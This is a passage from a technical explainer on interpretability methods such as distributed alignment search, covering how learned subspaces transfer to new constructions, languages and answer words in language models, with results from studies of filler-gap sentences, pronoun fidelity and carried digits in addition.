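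It is uncertain how often hidden pathways matter in unmodified models. Liu and Chen looked for successful patches in which out-of-range neurons supplied more than the model's typical preference for an answer. Such patches made up at most 0.8% of the successes of DAS and other standard methods. The share was 32% (49 of 154) on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from the direction it had first learned and from the direction along which states vary most. But in the models with planted pathways, the same test detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which only the combination of neurons was unusual. The low rates for standard methods are therefore weak evidence about states like (1, 3), where every number has a normal value.

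## Whether the subspace works on new inputs

DAS picks a subspace because patching it gives the right answers on the training pairs. If the test pairs have the same wording and answer words, any shortcut that worked in training will also work in the test. For example, if the only answers are "is" and "are", a direction that controls just those two words would look like a direction for grammatical number. A test with "has" and "have" could show that it isn't one.

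Inputs can be new in several ways, which expose different shortcuts:

| What is new | Example | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Cities missing from the training data | Relying on peculiarities of particular cities |
| Templates | New wording for a question about a city | Relying on the wording of the prompt |
| Answer words | "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are" | Controlling only particular words |
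| Constructions | Relative clauses instead of questions | Relying on one sentence pattern |
| Languages | Italian instead of English | Relying on English words |

RAVEL's two splits cover new entities and new templates. Studies of grammar have gone further.

### New constructions

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the person the man liked, and the place after "liked", where that person would usually be mentioned, is empty. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. Questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked" all have fillers and gaps, and most linguistic theories treat these constructions as closely related.

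To find out whether Pythia-1.4B does too, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six such constructions and tested them on a seventh, leaving out each construction in turn. They trained a separate direction at every layer and at each position from the filler to the verb. They also trained directions on sentences about people ("who") and tested them on sentences about things ("what"), and the reverse.

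The table gives average log odds ratios at the best layer, calculated from the regression they fitted to their results:

| Position patched | Training constructions | New construction | Training constructions, who/what switched | New construction, who/what switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| Article ("the") | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun ("man") | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
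| Verb ("liked") | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

On a new construction, the direction keeps 94% of its effect at the verb but about half at the filler. Switching between people and things reduces the effect at the filler more than changing the construction does, although linguistic theory gives no reason for this switch to matter. The direction at the filler therefore probably depends partly on the word "who", which five of the seven constructions share.

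The score at the verb is high partly because the answer comes next, and several constructions share answers such as a full stop or "him". This can't be the whole explanation, because the control with the same answers but no filler showed much less transfer.

Boguraev and colleagues also tested directions learned from one-clause sentences on longer sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", lost most of their effect at "said", and recovered by "liked". This pattern makes sense because no word before "said" shows that a second clause is coming.

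Kumon and Yanaka object in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that some answer words appeared in both training and testing, even when other material was replaced. They built a test set with an entirely separate vocabulary. DAS results varied considerably on it, while patching whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which requires no training, gave consistent results. This patching identified the same few attention heads in Pythia-1B for all the filler-gap constructions. That overlap supports the conclusion that the constructions share a mechanism, but the variation in DAS results suggests that a learned direction is a less reliable way to measure it.

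### New languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* tested transfer across fifteen languages in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. It covered subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, and sentences with gaps. For example, the researchers trained a direction on "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", then used it to patch the Italian versions.

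Two controls tested whether the directions were specific. One replaced the answers with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", and the other applied each direction to a different grammatical phenomenon. Transfer to other languages was significantly higher than in either control at every position in all four models.

Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar grammar. An increase of one standard deviation in grammatical distance lowered the log odds ratio by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the phenomenon and position.

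The researchers then changed the answers, for instance from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have". Transfer across languages still beat the control with unrelated words in every comparison for agreement, but for sentences with gaps it did so significantly in only 4 of 12. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of languages (seven) and to dividing by very high scores within each language. Even so, the evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker for sentences with gaps than for agreement.

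Because the templates are translations of each other, a direction might track a word's meaning, such as the idea of several men, instead of its grammar. The researchers reject this explanation partly because the directions worked with new answers, but new answers leave the subject of the sentence unchanged. They also reject it because transfer depended on grammatical similarity. However, they found that languages with similar grammar tend to share more related words and tokens, so this effect could come from vocabulary. Words such as "scissors", which are grammatically plural but can refer to one object, would be a better test.

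### Inputs on which explanations disagree

New inputs are especially useful if rival explanations predict different answers for them. For example, a text might refer to a plumber as "they", then to a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the plumber's pronoun. A model that links each person to a pronoun should answer "they". One that repeats the latest pronoun should answer "she", and one that follows stereotypes about plumbers should answer "he".

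*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* used Boundless DAS to look for a subspace for each of these explanations in six models. In a first search on mixed data, all three seemed to exist, with interchange accuracies between 0.60 and 1.00 at the best layers. The researchers then froze the subspaces and tested them on three datasets, each of which they had designed to isolate one explanation. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models:

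| Frozen subspace | Dataset for latest pronoun | Dataset for linked pronoun | Dataset for stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest pronoun | 0.68–0.99 | 0.12–0.83 | 0.00–0.58 |
| Linked pronoun | 0.26–0.55 | 0.30–0.56 | 0.33–0.94 |
| Stereotype | 0.14–0.63 | 0.33–0.70 | 0.40–0.82 |

In every model, the subspace for the latest pronoun was the most accurate of the three on its own dataset and the least accurate on the stereotype dataset, which is good evidence that it is distinct. The subspace for linked pronouns was never the most accurate on its own dataset. It and the stereotype subspace tend to succeed and fail together, so the researchers conclude that the two overlap, which the first search had not shown.

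The study also reports that the three mechanisms together account for 91–99.5% of the models' behavior. This figure measures the similarity between the actual pronoun probabilities and those predicted by a small model fitted to the results of whole-state patches, so it doesn't test the learned subspaces. Leaving out the linked pronoun sometimes improved the similarity.

### A failed search for the carried digit

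*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* is the addition study in which Boundless DAS failed despite using about half of the state. It compared two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and the final one after reinforcement learning. Both checkpoints wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The researchers chose pairs of four-digit problems so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit. Suppose the base is 1,232 + 4,143 = 5,375 and the source is 2,417 + 3,128 = 5,545. Both sums end in 5, but only the source carries a 1 into the tens column. Copying that carry into the base should give 5,385.

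They trained on 1,024 pairs at four layers and two places in the written reasoning. They used 256 other pairs to choose the best version, which for both checkpoints was at layer 7, just before the calculation for the column. They then tested it on 64 new pairs:

| Measure | After fine-tuning | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions patched, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact counterfactual answer, pairs used for choosing | 3.1% | 9.4% |
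| Exact counterfactual answer, new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Intended digit changed correctly, new pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved, new pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The patch gave the right answer for one new pair in the first checkpoint and eight in the second. Accuracy was also low on the pairs used for selection, so unusual test problems don't explain the failure. Training may have found no subspace that worked, or one that worked only on the training pairs. Overfitting is plausible because the rotation has millions of parameters and the researchers had only 1,024 pairs, compared with 20,000 in the Alpaca study.

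Two other methods also failed. Probes detected the carry with 71–74% accuracy at the end of the prompt, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value, but moving the state along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving it along random directions. After trying other layers and shorter spans on 16 problems, the researchers copied the whole layer-27 states of the eight tokens before the column's calculation. This never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs.

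Neither poor training nor the assumption of a linear subspace can explain why whole-state patching failed. The failure suggests that those eight tokens don't determine the carry by themselves. The model often writes the carry down earlier in its reasoning, so later tokens may still be able to attend to it there after a few states are patched. In the final checkpoint, blocking attention to both the sentence that computed the carry and the one that used it disrupted the answer more than blocking attention to two random sentences. Blocking only the sentence that used it made little difference. Blocking both also changed other digits, so the effect may not be specific to the carry.

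The model may still have a variable for the carry despite these failures. It could be at a site the researchers didn't test, spread over more tokens, or stored non-linearly. Or the model might add numbers without using a separate carry. The researchers say their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Training choices can also matter. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which applied DAS to addition and to calculations with months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B, started training within the main directions of variation to make it more stable. The researchers chose the learning rate and other settings on weekdays and reused them for the other tasks. If a search with reused settings fails, the settings may be the cause. Running the same search on a variable that patches can already change would help show whether the search can succeed with those settings.

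### Where an explanation works

Between complete success and failure, an average can hide a subspace that works perfectly on some inputs and badly on others. Li and colleagues developed a method to separate these inputs:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly without a patch.
2. Patch every pair of inputs in both directions. Link two inputs if both patched runs give the answer that the causal model predicts.
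3. Search this graph for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and check whether patches work within the predicted groups.

They first tried it on a version of GPT-2 Small that they trained to compute "(p and q) or r", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. They deliberately started with an incomplete hypothesis, whose only variable was the final answer. At an early position, DAS found a direction for this variable with an accuracy of about 78%.

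The graph split into inputs where "p and q" is false and inputs where it is true. When "p and q" is false, the answer is simply r, so a direction that carries only r appears to carry the answer. Across all inputs, such a direction fails when r is false in the source and "p and q" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. If p, q and r are independent and each is true half the time, its expected accuracy is

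$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 81\%$$

This is close to the observed 78%. Li and colleagues then added a variable for "p and q", and DAS found an almost perfect direction for it at a later position.

The method also works with whole-state patches. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements about people filling containers, then asked who had filled one of the containers. They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the right statement and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of the possible links were present. The main group was mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, so the hypothesis holds near the ends of the list and fails in the middle. When a classifier based on sparse-autoencoder latents selected new inputs, patches between them were 98% accurate.

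This group is more informative than the groups of English- and Spanish-speaking cities because it includes questions about different positions. Many of its links therefore require the patch to change the answer, so an ineffective patch would fail on them.

### What new inputs can't expose

A test can't detect a shortcut that works on all of its inputs. In the study by Boguraev and colleagues, for example, every gap is a missing direct object. Their results therefore don't show whether the same directions would work for "I know who the man talked about", where the gap follows a preposition.

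Some misleading patches work on every possible input. The mixed direction in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues is one example, and testing it on more pairs would not reveal the problem. Their MLP direction in GPT-2 Small also had its effect on new names and templates.

The training loss can also inflate a direction's effect on both familiar and new inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained with cross-entropy still moved the output too far on new sentence templates. If whole-state patching shifts the log odds by 2 on both sets of inputs and a learned direction shifts them by 6 on both, the direction transfers perfectly, but two-thirds of its effect is excess. The studies of gaps and of multiple languages both trained with cross-entropy and compared learned effects with each other, so their transfer scores can't measure this excess. Detecting it would require whole-state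 patching on the new inputs.
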